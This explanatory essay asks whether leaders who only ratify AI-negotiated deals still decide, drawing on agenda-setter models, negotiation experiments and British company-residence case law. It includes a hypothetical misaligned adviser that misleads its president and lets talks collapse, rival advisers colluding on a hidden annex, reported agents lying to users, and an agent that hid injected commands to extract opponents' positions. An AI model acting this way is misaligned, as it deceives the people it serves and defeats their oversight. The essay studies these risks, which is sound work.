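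To learn which of these is closer to the truth, researchers would have to spend months following people who hold real power as they receive advice that is usually good but occasionally wrong. A government could hardly let anyone plant false advice in its foreign ministry. A city council or medium-sized company might agree to a safer version, in which the planted errors involve small sums and someone corrects them before the money moves.

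## If AI systems negotiate and humans only ratify, who shapes the deal?

Whoever writes the draft usually shapes the deal. A leader who can only say yes or no can block a deal she knows is worse than no deal, but the negotiator chooses which of the deals she would accept she actually gets. She may also have trouble telling how good that deal is. In one trial with real goods, people whose weaker AI agents got them worse prices rated their deals just as fair as people with stronger agents did.

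### The only draft on the table

Suppose Orvia's president lets her AI system conduct the fishing talks and keeps only the power to ratify, which means accepting or rejecting the negotiated deal. Orvia controls 100 fishing grounds in the strait, and the treaty will settle how many it opens to Tessel's boats. The president wants to open 50, to bring in licence fees while leaving enough fish for Orvia's own fleet. If the talks fail, an old agreement keeps 20 open. She judges every outcome by its distance from 50, so she would accept any number from 20 to 80.

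If the system wants all 100 grounds opened, its best move is to negotiate a treaty that opens 80. That is as far from her preferred 50 as the current 20 is, so she gains nothing from the eleven weeks of talks. She still signs, assuming she says yes when two options are equally good. Tessel would have accepted 50, since that is thirty more grounds than it has now, but the system never offered it.

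*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this arrangement, in which an agenda-setter chooses a proposal that others can only accept or reject. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind officials such as school superintendents, who want the largest budget they can get and must put it to a local vote. How much they get depends on what happens if the voters refuse. For example, a highway department can get voters to approve a more expensive new bridge if the old one is in worse shape.

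In their model, the law usually fixes this fall-back, the agenda-setter can't change it, and the voters know what it is. But Orvia's president knows only what her briefs tell her. If the system convinces her that Tessel is about to tear up the old agreement and leave just 5 grounds open, she will accept a treaty that opens 95. That is 45 away from her ideal, while refusing would have left her only 30 away. The brief could describe every clause of the treaty accurately, because the system has to mislead her only about what happens if she refuses.

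| Situation | Deals she would sign | Treaty she gets | Distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal leaves 20 grounds open, and she knows it | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 |
| No deal leaves 20 open, but she believes it leaves 5 | 5 to 95 | 95 | 45 |
| No deal leaves 40 open, and she knows it | 40 to 60 | 60 | 10 |
| She can change the draft | Any draft, once she has changed it | 50 | 0 |

An agenda-setter can also influence the outcome by proposing nothing. If 60 grounds were already open, the president would want to close ten of them. A system trying to open 100 couldn't get her to accept more than 60, so it would make no proposal. The president would receive no draft and might conclude that there was nothing to negotiate. Similarly, in Romer and Rosenthal's model, officials never propose a budget below the one they would get anyway.

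### Amendments and rival drafts

The president does much better if she can change the draft. She crosses out 80 and writes 50, and Tessel accepts because 50 is still better than 20. Legislatures make the same distinction between an open rule, which allows amendments, and a closed rule, which allows only a vote on the text as it stands.

Amending a treaty is harder than amending a budget, since the other side has to agree to the change. If the president reads in the brief that Tessel will walk away from anything below 80, she may not try. Her changes can also make the deal worse when she understands it less well than the system does. In the trading game described earlier, Zhu and colleagues found that the AI's proposals created more joint gains than the players' own, and that players lost some of this advantage when they changed or ignored the AI's proposals.

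A rival draft can help a president who doesn't have time to write her own. Suppose the fisheries ministry wants to open no grounds at all and submits a treaty that opens 25. The president prefers that to 80, so the system has to come down to 74 to win her signature. The ministry then moves up to 27, the system comes down again, and the two drafts end up close to her ideal of 50. Each drafter has to get closer to that ideal than the other does, even though neither cares about it.

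This works because the two drafters want opposite things. If the second draft came from another AI system that also wanted all 100 grounds opened, neither system would gain by undercutting the other, and both could submit 80. The president would see two independent teams agree and would probably feel reassured.

Sharing the decision among colleagues can give an AI system more control over the deal. Suppose three ministries each receive 30 of the 90 million a year that Orvia earns from licences, and they vote by majority on an AI system's proposals, which move the money to a data centre. Each proposal passes because it gives two of the ministries a million more than they had before. The first gives the navy and the trade ministry 31 million each, fisheries nothing and the data centre 28 million. The second gives trade 32 million, fisheries 1 million, the navy nothing and the data centre 57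 million. The third gives fisheries 2 million, the navy 1 million, trade nothing and the data centre 87 million.

Thinking ahead would not necessarily protect these short-sighted ministers. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) study voters who think ahead and an agenda-setter who makes a series of proposals, adjusting each to the results of earlier votes. In a wide range of problems, including dividing money, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point. A president who decides alone can't be outvoted like this. Once she has signed a treaty that opens 80 grounds, a later proposal must be at least as good for her as that treaty to win her approval.

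### Does a strict parliament help?

The political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international talks as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and must each get the result accepted at home. Putnam calls the deals that would pass at home the "win-set". Diplomats sometimes welcome a difficult parliament because a small win-set lets them honestly tell the other side that they would like to concede more but their parliament would never allow it. But a small win-set is also less likely to overlap with the other side's, and without an overlap there is no deal.

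Suppose Orvia's parliament must also approve the treaty and would reject anything above 60. Tessel wants as many grounds as it can get, and would have pushed the president up to 80. A negotiator who shares her aims can point to parliament and hold Tessel to 60. He can also keep quiet about the exact limit, claim that even 50 would be hard to get through parliament, and perhaps settle at 50.

A system that wants all 100 grounds opened has to respect the same limit, so a strict parliament helps the president even when her negotiator is disloyal. But it helps her less, because the system has no reason to hide the limit from Tessel. If the system reveals that parliament would go as high as 60, Tessel has no reason to accept less. The system would also like to raise the limit. Putnam describes how negotiators on opposite sides can help each other win approval at home, because the deal needs approval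 on both sides. If Orvia's AI system also briefs members of parliament, it can influence what they expect to happen without a treaty, as it did with the president.

Putnam also notes that the negotiator has his own veto. A deal that both countries would ratify may never be made if the negotiator dislikes it. If the system wanted Orvia's waters closed, it could let the talks collapse at 50 and report that Tessel had been stubborn. The president and parliament would then never get to vote on the treaty they wanted.

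### How do AI agents bargain for people?

Negotiation experiments with AI agents have mostly involved chairs, bicycles and used cars. They show how much a deal depends on the negotiator and how much of the negotiator's influence the person it represents can see, but they can't show whether an AI system would betray a government.

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents then negotiated over a chair, a lease and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with friendly instructions reached more deals but took less for themselves in each, while agents with forceful instructions took more. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences came from the instructions people wrote.

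The agent that took the most for itself hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. A negotiator whose limit leaks out will usually be pushed to that limit, so an AI delegate doesn't have to be disloyal to bring home the treaty that opens 80 grounds. It may just be easy to trick. (The other agents disliked dealing with this one, and their ratings put it in the bottom 4%.)

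The choice of model can also affect the deal. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with one another as buyers and sellers. Stronger models generally got better prices, and some buyers' agents exceeded their users' budgets. Changing the seller's model made much more difference than changing the buyer's. It moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points against a weak buyer, whereas changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points against a weak seller. Only the sellers were told what the goods had cost, so a better model may be worth more to the side with better information.

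Bigger models don't always bargain better, though. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports a link between size and performance among Google's Gemini models but no consistent one across all the models tested. A government that buys the most capable system can't assume it has bought the best negotiator.

The most obvious measure of success, how often agents reach a deal, can hide both lost gains and disloyalty. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents reached agreement 99.4% of the time when the seller moved first, almost as often as perfectly rational bargainers would. But they took about three rounds, compared with one and a half for the rational bargainers. After losses from the delay, they kept 66% of the possible gains, while the rational bargainers would keep 93%. Loyalty is even harder to judge from such figures,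 because an agent could close every deal while breaching every duty to the person it represents. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a person's behalf, starts from the duties that American law gives to human agents, such as acting loyally and keeping confidences.

### Do people notice a worse deal?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best test so far, because it used real people and their belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got $100 to spend. Their Claude agents then traded with one another on the office messaging system for a week, without asking anyone to approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

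Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and only one counted. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a user roughly an eighth of the price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

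Afterwards, people rated how fair each deal was, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

This is limited evidence, because the participants worked for the company that made the agents and few people will worry about $3 on a second-hand lamp. They might look much harder at the price of a house. Still, the reason they missed the difference probably applies to larger deals too. Someone who sells a bicycle for $38 doesn't see the $65 that a better agent would have got. People did catch a different kind of mistake, such as when one agent bought a snowboard for a man who already owned the same model. Orvia's president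 would similarly notice a treaty that gave away her capital, but one that opens 80 grounds looks reasonable unless she knows that 50 was available.

Telling the agents to bargain hard made no significant difference in Anthropic's trial, but instructions mattered a great deal in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition. The employees in Anthropic's trial described what they wanted in interviews of less than ten minutes, while the competitors spent days testing and rewriting their instructions. A leader who tells her system to "be tough" may therefore have less influence over it than she thinks.

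Nobody in Anthropic's trial had a veto. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a set-up close to the president's, in which stand-ins for human users did have one. The agents negotiated in a channel the user could not see, reported back privately, and needed the user's consent before a deal became final. In 14.3% of games, an agent treated its own user badly. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another claimed it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

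Much of the behaviour that Pan and colleagues call misaligned could be carelessness, and nothing suggests that the agents had long-term aims. One AI model played the user and another judged the transcripts, so the rate might be different with real people. For a ratifier, the most important finding is that bad behaviour had no relation to how good the final deal was. A president who checked only whether her treaties turned out well would not learn that some of the reports behind them were false.

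### Would rival advisers favour each other?

In AI Futures Project's scenario, AI systems on opposite sides divide up space behind a public treaty. A more ordinary version could appear in a fishing agreement. Suppose the advisers to Orvia and Tessel both want more computing power. The treaty they draft includes an annex that sets up a joint monitoring centre for the strait, with a very large data centre that the two systems will run. In its brief, each adviser tells its own leader that the other country insisted on the annex. Each leader still prefers the treaty to no treaty, so both sign. They could discover the trick in a short telephone call, but only if one of them thought to ask about the annex.

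There is no direct evidence of AI advisers doing this to the people they represent. The closest research is about prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximise its own firm's long-term profit and did not suggest that it cooperate. The agents could communicate only through the prices they set. The agents soon settled on prices well above the competitive level, and with one set of instructions their combined profits came close to what a single monopolist would earn.

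Economists call this tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without agreeing to. The agents' written plans suggest how it happened. Only 239 of the roughly 88,000 sentences in them mention a price war, but 221 of those are about avoiding one. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent charged substantially more. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, so two years of AI progress had not removed the tendency.

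However, the pricing agents served their firms' interests by earning them more money at their customers' expense. A similar pattern between Orvia's and Tessel's advisers might even be welcome, if both avoided threats because they expected retaliation. The victims would be those outside the negotiation, such as a third country whose boats also fish in the strait. The experiments show that AI systems on opposite sides can find an arrangement that suits both, without a secret channel and without anyone asking them to. Advisers who wanted to favour each other would need that ability. They would also need a shared interest that conflicts with their leaders' interests, and the pricing agents had none.

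Coordination also breaks down fairly easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two similar agents instructed to think long-term charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less information about past prices. It was 2% to 8% against a simpler learning algorithm, and 3% with five sellers. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one only lowered the markup to 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

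The way a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared agents that saw every past price, including their rival's, with agents that saw only occasional summaries of their own results. When paired with their own kind, agents with the full price history could keep prices high, while those with only summaries drifted towards competitive prices. The researchers conclude that regulators can't judge such agents just by examining the model and its instructions.

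Based on these results, a government that wants its adviser to stay independent of its rival's could choose a system of a different design and give it different information. It should not assume that separate systems will stay independent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to work separately had coordinated with one another.

### The same model on both sides

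Orvia and Tessel might also buy the same AI model. Neither country would then have the weaker model, as the employees with Haiku did when their colleagues had Opus. The two systems might also agree more easily, since *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* reports that agents from the same model family reached deals more often than agents from different families, with one exception.

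Copies of a model don't automatically take each other's side. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, every agent was a copy of GPT-4o-mini, yet the forceful ones still took more from the others, and one tricked its opponents into revealing their positions. Each copy followed the instructions of the person it represented. This is fairly good evidence about ordinary models with no aims of their own, but weak evidence about a misaligned model, which might treat its instructions as an obstacle.

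If training had given the model an aim that nobody intended, both copies would probably have it. Each could infer the other's aim from its own, so they would not need to strike a bargain. Orvia and Tessel would then be two human factions fronting for a single AI faction, and the rivalry that might have exposed one adviser's lies would be gone. Using the smaller version of the same model might not help if Keppo and colleagues' results on prices carry over to diplomacy.

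Sharing a model causes problems even when the model has no aims of its own. Tessel's officials could rehearse the talks thousands of times against their own copy to learn which threats make it give way. They would not have Orvia's private instructions, but they might learn a good deal about how Orvia's adviser reacts. The two copies may also overlook the same option, such as rotating the fishing grounds each year, and then neither leader will hear of it. The company that supplies the model would also have influence over both sides, and one faulty update could change the advice both countries receive at once.

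### What the veto leaves to the negotiator

How much power the president's veto gives her depends on what happens if she rejects the deal. Some evidence for this comes from school budget votes in Oregon, the kind of vote that Romer and Rosenthal first studied. Until 1987, if voters in a school district rejected a proposed budget, spending could fall to a very low level or even to zero. From 1987 to 1990, it could not fall below the previous year's amount. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this minimum sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of refusal.

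Orvia could try something similar. If the two countries agreed before the talks that 40 grounds would stay open if the talks failed, the system could get the president to accept at most 60. That would leave her 10 from her ideal instead of 30, even if she read no more of her briefs than she does now. It would also be harder to frighten her with stories about the old agreement, because the guarantee would be in writing and her lawyers could check it. However, someone other than the system would have to negotiate the guarantee.

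Even a strong fall-back leaves the negotiator with a lot of influence. It decides which subjects the treaty covers and which of the acceptable deals reaches the president, and it can keep a deal from reaching her at all. She can regain some of this influence by getting involved earlier. In Pan and colleagues' games, users who discussed their aims with their agents and took part throughout got 13.7% more on average than users whose agents worked alone from a written description of the same preferences. Users who spoke up only at the start got 7% more. Users who were present but always answered with something like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing, although they too had to consent to the final deal.

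Most of that gain came from haggling over a single price or sum of money. In two games where the sides divided several goods that they valued differently, taking part made no significant difference. A treaty usually resembles those two games more than it resembles haggling over a price. To do better in such games, a negotiator has to find out what each side can most easily give up, and the president may not know that about her own country until somebody at the fisheries ministry tells her.

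## How have law and diplomacy judged whether a nominal leader decides?

In tax cases, British judges have usually held that a company's directors make a decision if they know what they are signing and could refuse, even when someone else wrote the document and they hardly examined it. By that standard, the president of Orvia makes her own decisions. Judges are stricter when directors act on instructions rather than advice, but an AI adviser can get its way without giving an instruction.

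### Shadow directors

Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006, in *Part 10 A company's directors*, defines a "shadow director" as a person whose directions or instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow. Some of a director's legal duties then apply to that person too, even though they don't sit on the board.

The word "accustomed" means that obeying one order isn't enough. Signing forty replies unaltered over eleven weeks would look like a habit, but it would have to be a habit of following instructions. Under the section, giving professional advice that the directors follow doesn't by itself make someone a shadow director. Without this exception, a solicitor whose clients follow his advice might be a shadow director of dozens of companies. Similar exceptions cover officials using statutory powers and ministers offering guidance. Witney considers it quite hard to become a shadow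 director under this definition, and notes that directors who merely seek an outsider's advice don't make him one.

The line between advice and instructions is blurred, though. In Deverell (2000), the Court of Appeal held that non-professional advice can count as a direction even if the directors have not given up their own judgement. In a 2006 tax case, the same court took a more relaxed view of outside influence, and TaxationWeb's *Company residence central management and control* asked whether it had implicitly overturned Deverell. The two decisions may be compatible because they serve different purposes. Several people can share responsibility for a company's conduct, so a court can hold an influential outsider responsible without finding that the board decided nothing.

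Someone who openly does a director's job without the title is a "de facto director" and has the same duties as a real one. *Dangers of acting as a de facto or shadow director*, from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, gives examples such as negotiating with outsiders for the board and appointing senior managers. An AI delegate also negotiates with outsiders, while an AI adviser is more like a shadow director.

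However, Section 251 applies only to a "person". A company counts as one, so a court could perhaps treat the firm that supplies an AI system as a shadow director. That might work if the firm had tuned the adviser to serve the firm's interests. If nobody chose the adviser's aims, the firm has given no instructions, and the court has nobody to hold responsible.

### A decision that "made itself"

Tax judges often have to work out who really runs a company, because its directors may sit in one country while somebody in another makes the decisions. The leading case, from 1906, concerned the De Beers diamond company. Its mines and head office were in South Africa, but directors in London controlled the diamond contracts, the use of profits and most of the spending. The House of Lords ruled that a company resides where its central management and control actually is. In a later case, the boards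 of three Kenyan companies had let their British parent company run them. The judges treated all three as British because the parent actually managed them, even though their own boards were supposed to.

Few boards are so uninvolved. In the Court of Appeal's *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), usually called Wood v Holden, the board did sign the documents. Ron and Gail Wood wanted to sell a chain of greetings-card shops without a large tax bill. On the advice of the couple's accountants, Price Waterhouse, an offshore company sold nearly half of the business to a Dutch company, Eulalia, for £23.7 million. Three months later Eulalia sold that share on for £30.8 million. About £12.3 million in tax depended on where Eulalia's decisions were really made.

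Eulalia's only director was a trust company belonging to the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The trust company signed a purchase agreement that differed from Price Waterhouse's draft only in details such as names, addresses and a registration number. The evidence did not show that it had considered how Price Waterhouse arrived at the price.

The tax commissioners who first heard the case thought the trust company had not really decided anything. They admitted that it had strong commercial reasons to accept the later sale, and wrote that to a considerable extent "the decision made itself". But they held that an effective decision requires some minimum level of information.

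The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Chadwick held that an ill-informed decision is still a decision, even if the director could be accused of neglecting his duty. He distinguished an outsider who proposes, advises and influences from one who dictates. Although Price Waterhouse had expected the trust company to agree, there was no evidence that Price Waterhouse had dictated the answer. The judges accepted, however, that directors who sign "mindlessly", without thinking what the documents are, may not be managing the company. Sir Christopher Staughton added that the trust company had the right and the power to refuse, though it might have had every incentive to go ahead.

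This standard is low, since a board can meet it while approving everything it receives without scrutiny. Murray argues in *Degree of Influence* that the case was wrongly decided. But a much higher standard would also cause problems. Subsidiaries normally follow their parent company's wishes, and boards often accept proposals from people who know more than they do. If that were enough to shift control away from the board, several countries might claim to tax the same company, and many companies would count as controlled by their accountants.

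The outcome also depended on who had to prove what. The Woods had to show that the tax assessment was wrong. Once they had produced documents and witnesses indicating that control lay in Amsterdam, the judges expected the tax authority to offer evidence of control from Britain, and it had none. Anyone who suspected that an AI system was running Orvia would similarly need evidence, because the official papers would show a president who reads her briefs and signs the replies.

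Signatures don't always settle who runs a company. In *Laerstate BV v Revenue & Customs* (2009), the First-tier Tribunal (Tax) considered a Dutch company that owned a large stake in London-listed Lonrho. Laerstate's owner, the German investor Dieter Bock, became Lonrho's joint chief executive in 1993. Laerstate's other director, Johannes Trapman, lived in the Netherlands and signed many of its minutes and contracts. He received no pay and took no part in the financing, for which Bock had personally borrowed £125 million. The tribunal ruled that Laerstate was resident in the UK. In a later case, another tribunal described Bock as making strategic decisions himself.

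### The directors in Jersey

That later case reached the Court of Appeal as *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020), and its directors had taken far more trouble than directors who merely rubber-stamp decisions. In 2004 the Development Securities group set up three companies in Jersey to buy some of its assets for much more than they were worth. One was to pay about £27.4 million for subsidiaries with a market value of £17.6 million. The group would supply the money, and the inflated prices would create tax losses worth about £8 million to it, as long as the companies were managed in Jersey when they bought the assets.

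Three of the four directors were based in Jersey. Their first board meeting lasted from about 11 a.m. to 4 p.m., with a break for lunch. They obtained legal advice in Britain and Jersey, asked about stamp duty and spotted an inconsistency in the paperwork. On 20 July, forty days after the companies were formed, the Jersey directors resigned and left them in British hands, as the group had planned.

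The tribunal that heard the evidence found that the directors had checked whether the deal was lawful but had never considered whether it was a good idea, either for their companies or for the group. It relied heavily on the administrator's handwritten notes from the meetings, which referred to an "instruction" from the parent company. It gave little weight to the formal minutes, which recorded that the board had approved the deal "after consideration". A second tribunal reversed this ruling, but the Court of Appeal restored it, so for tax purposes the parent company had made the decision in Britain.

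The Jersey directors failed the test that Eulalia's board passed, even though they seem to have examined their documents at least as closely as ABN AMRO's trust company did. The trust company accepted a proposal that made commercial sense, and nobody had ordered it to. The Jersey directors thought they were under orders, and their purchases, which brought their own companies no commercial benefit, are hard to explain except as obedience to someone else.

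A misaligned adviser could avoid leaving that sort of clue. If the president of Orvia signed a treaty that gave her country nothing, a judge might well wonder whose interests she was serving. But a treaty that opened 80 fishing grounds when she would have preferred 50 would still bring in licence fees, and she could give sensible reasons for signing it.

The judges disagreed about how much thought a decision needs. Lord Justice Nugee accepted the result but had considerable doubts about the first tribunal's reasoning. He thought the parent's instruction explained why the directors decided to buy the assets, and did not show that they had decided nothing. Lord Justice David Richards, who had no such doubts, thought that directors who act on an instruction leave the decision with whoever gave it, however carefully they check the legal details. He added that obeying a lawful instruction from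 a parent company need not breach a director's duties as long as creditors aren't affected, which means a board can be a front without doing anything wrong.

Australia's High Court had been stricter in 2016. It asked why a board that meets only to rubber-stamp decisions made elsewhere should count for more than one that never meets. The judges said courts should not follow Wood v Holden if it allowed such a charade.

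The British ruling leaves the question partly open. The companies had not formally offered other grounds for upholding the second tribunal's decision, so the judges considered only whether that tribunal's reasons were sound. Hughes and Kanczula (2021) say in *Definitely maybe?* that this makes the judgment a significantly weaker guide to the test.

### The advisers in Manchukuo

Diplomats have faced the same question about a state. Japan's army seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1931. The following year a new state called Manchukuo appeared there, headed by Pu Yi, who had been emperor of China as a boy. The League of Nations sent a commission led by Lord Lytton, which published its findings in *Situation in Manchuria* (Lytton, 1932).

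Time's *Japan China Five Wise Westerners* quotes the Lytton Commission's finding that Manchukuo could not have been formed without Japanese troops and the activities of Japanese officials. The commission concluded that, although Chinese residents headed the government departments, Japanese officials and advisers held the main political and administrative power. According to *After the enquiry the Lytton Report*, the commission also drew on written complaints that many people sent despite their fears, and it judged the new state to be unwelcome to the population.

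The international lawyer James Crawford later described similar signs of a puppet state in *The Creation of States in International Law*. Foreign force sets the state up, most of its people don't support it, foreigners fill its important posts, and another country directs it on important matters.

Only the last of these signs would be much use in Orvia, because nobody invaded the country, the president won an election, every official is Orvian, and the citizens may even like the treaty. The commission's approach to Manchukuo's origins, asking what would have happened without the Japanese, is more helpful. An investigator could similarly ask which of Orvia's policies would survive without the adviser.

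The commission proposed that Manchuria have an autonomous government under Chinese sovereignty, with its own foreign advisers. So it accepted foreign advisers as long as the government they advised was a real one, which presumably meant, among other things, that the government could dismiss them.

Japan supplied some of the commission's evidence. The Japanese Government declared in its official reply that it had constantly done everything in its power to provide information and assist the investigation. An inquiry often has to get some of its evidence from a suspect, but the commission could at least compare Japan's evidence with the letters. If investigators in Orvia used the foreign ministry's AI system to search the archives, they would depend far more heavily on the system they were investigating.

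### When a score is the decision

European data-protection law deals more directly with people who sign off on a computer's output. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each result, but the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a loan. In the UK, the test under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether there was "meaningful human involvement".

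These rules protect the loan applicant, not the lender who has come to depend on the score, and a fishing treaty isn't a decision about an individual. Still, under the SCHUFA ruling, the decision is made by whoever or whatever settled the answer, even though a different organisation formally gave it. That is closer to the idea of real authority than Wood v Holden, in which the judges looked for the person who said yes.

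| Test | What counts as evidence | Who must prove it | How a well-advised front could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow director | A habit of following someone's directions or instructions | Whoever makes the allegation | Describe the instructions as professional advice |
| Company residence | Who made the main decisions, according to letters, notes and witnesses | The taxpayer, until it has shown enough to shift the burden to the tax authority | Discuss the merits at every meeting and never mention an instruction |
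| Puppet state | Foreign force, foreign control of the administration and popular opposition | Nobody formally, since the Lytton commission gathered its own evidence | Put local people in the important posts and keep the public content |
| Automated decision | How heavily people rely on the computer's output | The organisation, which must be able to show that it followed the rules | Have employees overrule a few results each month |

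### Questioning an adviser that isn't a person

Advisers already help their clients prepare for such tests. Before the Jersey companies existed, the accounting firm PwC warned that formal approval of the deal by the parent company might undermine the claim that the board was in control. PwC also suggested that the directors explain the later move to Britain as a matter of "administrative convenience", which the first tribunal found completely implausible. An AI adviser could coach a president in the same way, by adding two rejected options to each brief, suggesting a question for her to ask, and drafting minutes that record a lively discussion.

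The first tribunal in the Jersey case trusted the handwritten notes because the directors all considered the administrator an accurate note-taker, and she had clearly tried to record the discussions. If the AI system that advises Orvia's cabinet also takes notes at its meetings, investigators can't count on the same accuracy. They would do better with records that the adviser neither writes nor edits, such as the president's comments in the margin or letters from officials who disagreed with her. Logs of her conversations with the system would also help, if the government keeps them. Whether such logs are kept is one of the points in dispute over the White House's use of chatbots.

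Several parts of the legal tests would apply to an AI adviser with little change. A judge can ask whether the president knew what she was signing, whether she discussed the merits or only the legal details, and whether she could have refused. With these questions, a judge would identify a minister who signs AI-drafted papers unread, and might also identify a leader who no longer asks whether a plan is good and checks only that her lawyers have approved it.

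Testimony is harder to replace. The first tribunal in the Jersey case sat for ten days and heard witnesses. Michael Marx, the executive behind the plan, acknowledged that the group wanted some control over the transactions. He also made clear that he didn't trust the group's company secretary, whom it had placed on the Jersey boards, to make his own commercial decisions. The tribunal called the secretary a puppet. Human witnesses can contradict one another, and they can go to prison for lying under oath. An AI system can answer questions about its advice, but it can't be imprisoned for lying, and even an honest system may give a wrong account of why it recommended something.

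Human witnesses also forget. When the Woods' case was heard, more than seven years after the sale, the man from ABN AMRO's trust company could no longer specifically remember the events. If a government has kept the model and all its inputs, investigators can run it again on the same brief, which they can't do with an accountant, and see whether it makes the same recommendation.

The distinction between advice and instructions applies least well to AI advisers. People follow instructions from other people because refusing has consequences, such as losing a job or a client. An adviser that controls the facts doesn't need to threaten consequences, because it can make its preferred option look like the sensible one. The president of Orvia is free to refuse, sees no reason to, and can honestly tell a court that nobody gave her orders. Under Wood v Holden she would probably win, even if the system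 had chosen every fact she relied on.

A court could catch that kind of front only by asking what the president could have known without her adviser. The commissioners who first heard the Woods' case came closest to this when they asked what the trust company knew about the price, but the Court of Appeal ruled that the company's knowledge didn't matter.

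## What could be measured to show whether leaders still decide?

A leader still makes the decisions if her faction would have acted differently had she wanted something else. Nobody can directly observe what it would have done, but investigators can estimate this by changing the leader, the adviser or the advice in an exercise and seeing which decisions change.

To show that a leader still decides, the decisions have to change in the direction she wanted. If the president of Orvia had wanted to keep Tessel's boats out, and her AI system had drafted a more polite treaty that opened the same 80 grounds, her wishes would have affected the text but not the outcome. Instructions she wrote for the system beforehand also count as her influence, even if she then approves everything it drafts.

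A decision can also depend on both the leader and the adviser. If the treaty would have been different under another president or with another AI system, both influenced it, as a minister and a good civil servant usually do. The president is a front if the AI system alone made a difference.

### Why the overruling rate is a poor guide

The easiest thing to count is how often a leader overrules her adviser, but that count alone doesn't show whether she still decides. A careful president might read the briefs for all forty of her system's replies, find that 95% match what she wants, and overrule the other two. A careless president might also receive forty replies, of which only half match what she wants, but read just four of the briefs. If she dislikes two of those four replies, she also overrules two, but she has signed about eighteen others that she would have rejected if she had read the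 briefs.

An adviser that has learned what a leader objects to will stop proposing it, so she may never need to overrule the adviser. Her views then shape every draft, but the drafts contain no record of her influence.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people rely on AI, uses two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's advice. If the president starts out disagreeing with ten of forty recommendations and switches on eight, her agreement fraction is 95% and her switch fraction is 80%. If she starts out disagreeing with three and switches on one, her agreement fraction is still 95%, but her switch fraction is 33%. To tell these cases apart, somebody has to know what she thought before she saw the advice.

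### How far does she move?

When the decision is a number, psychologists often calculate the weight of advice:

|final − first| / |advice − first|.

If the president would open 50 fishing grounds, the system recommends 80 and she settles on 74, she has moved 24 of the 30 grounds that separated them, so the weight is 0.8. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. (People occasionally overshoot the advice. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* follows the usual practice of counting those cases as 1.)

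*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advice from a source that seemed poor, 37% when they had no reason to think the source good or bad, and 48% when it seemed good. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians who estimated patients' chances of surviving two weeks gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to another clinician's.

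A high weight can be reasonable. The average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than one alone, so it is often sensible to move halfway, or further if the adviser knows more. The subject matters more than the size of the move. The president should probably accept something close to the system's figure for how many cod live in the strait. But if she moves just as far on how many fishing jobs she would give up for a better gas deal, that suggests the system is supplying her aims as well as her facts.

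The formula doesn't work when her first judgement equals the advice, because it would divide by zero. Averages can also mislead, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out. A leader who moves 30% of the way toward the advice every time has an average weight of 0.3, and so does one who ignores seven recommendations and adopts three in full. If one of those three was about the naval base, the average wouldn't show that the leader fully adopted the advice on the only decision that matters.

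### Can she tell good advice from bad?

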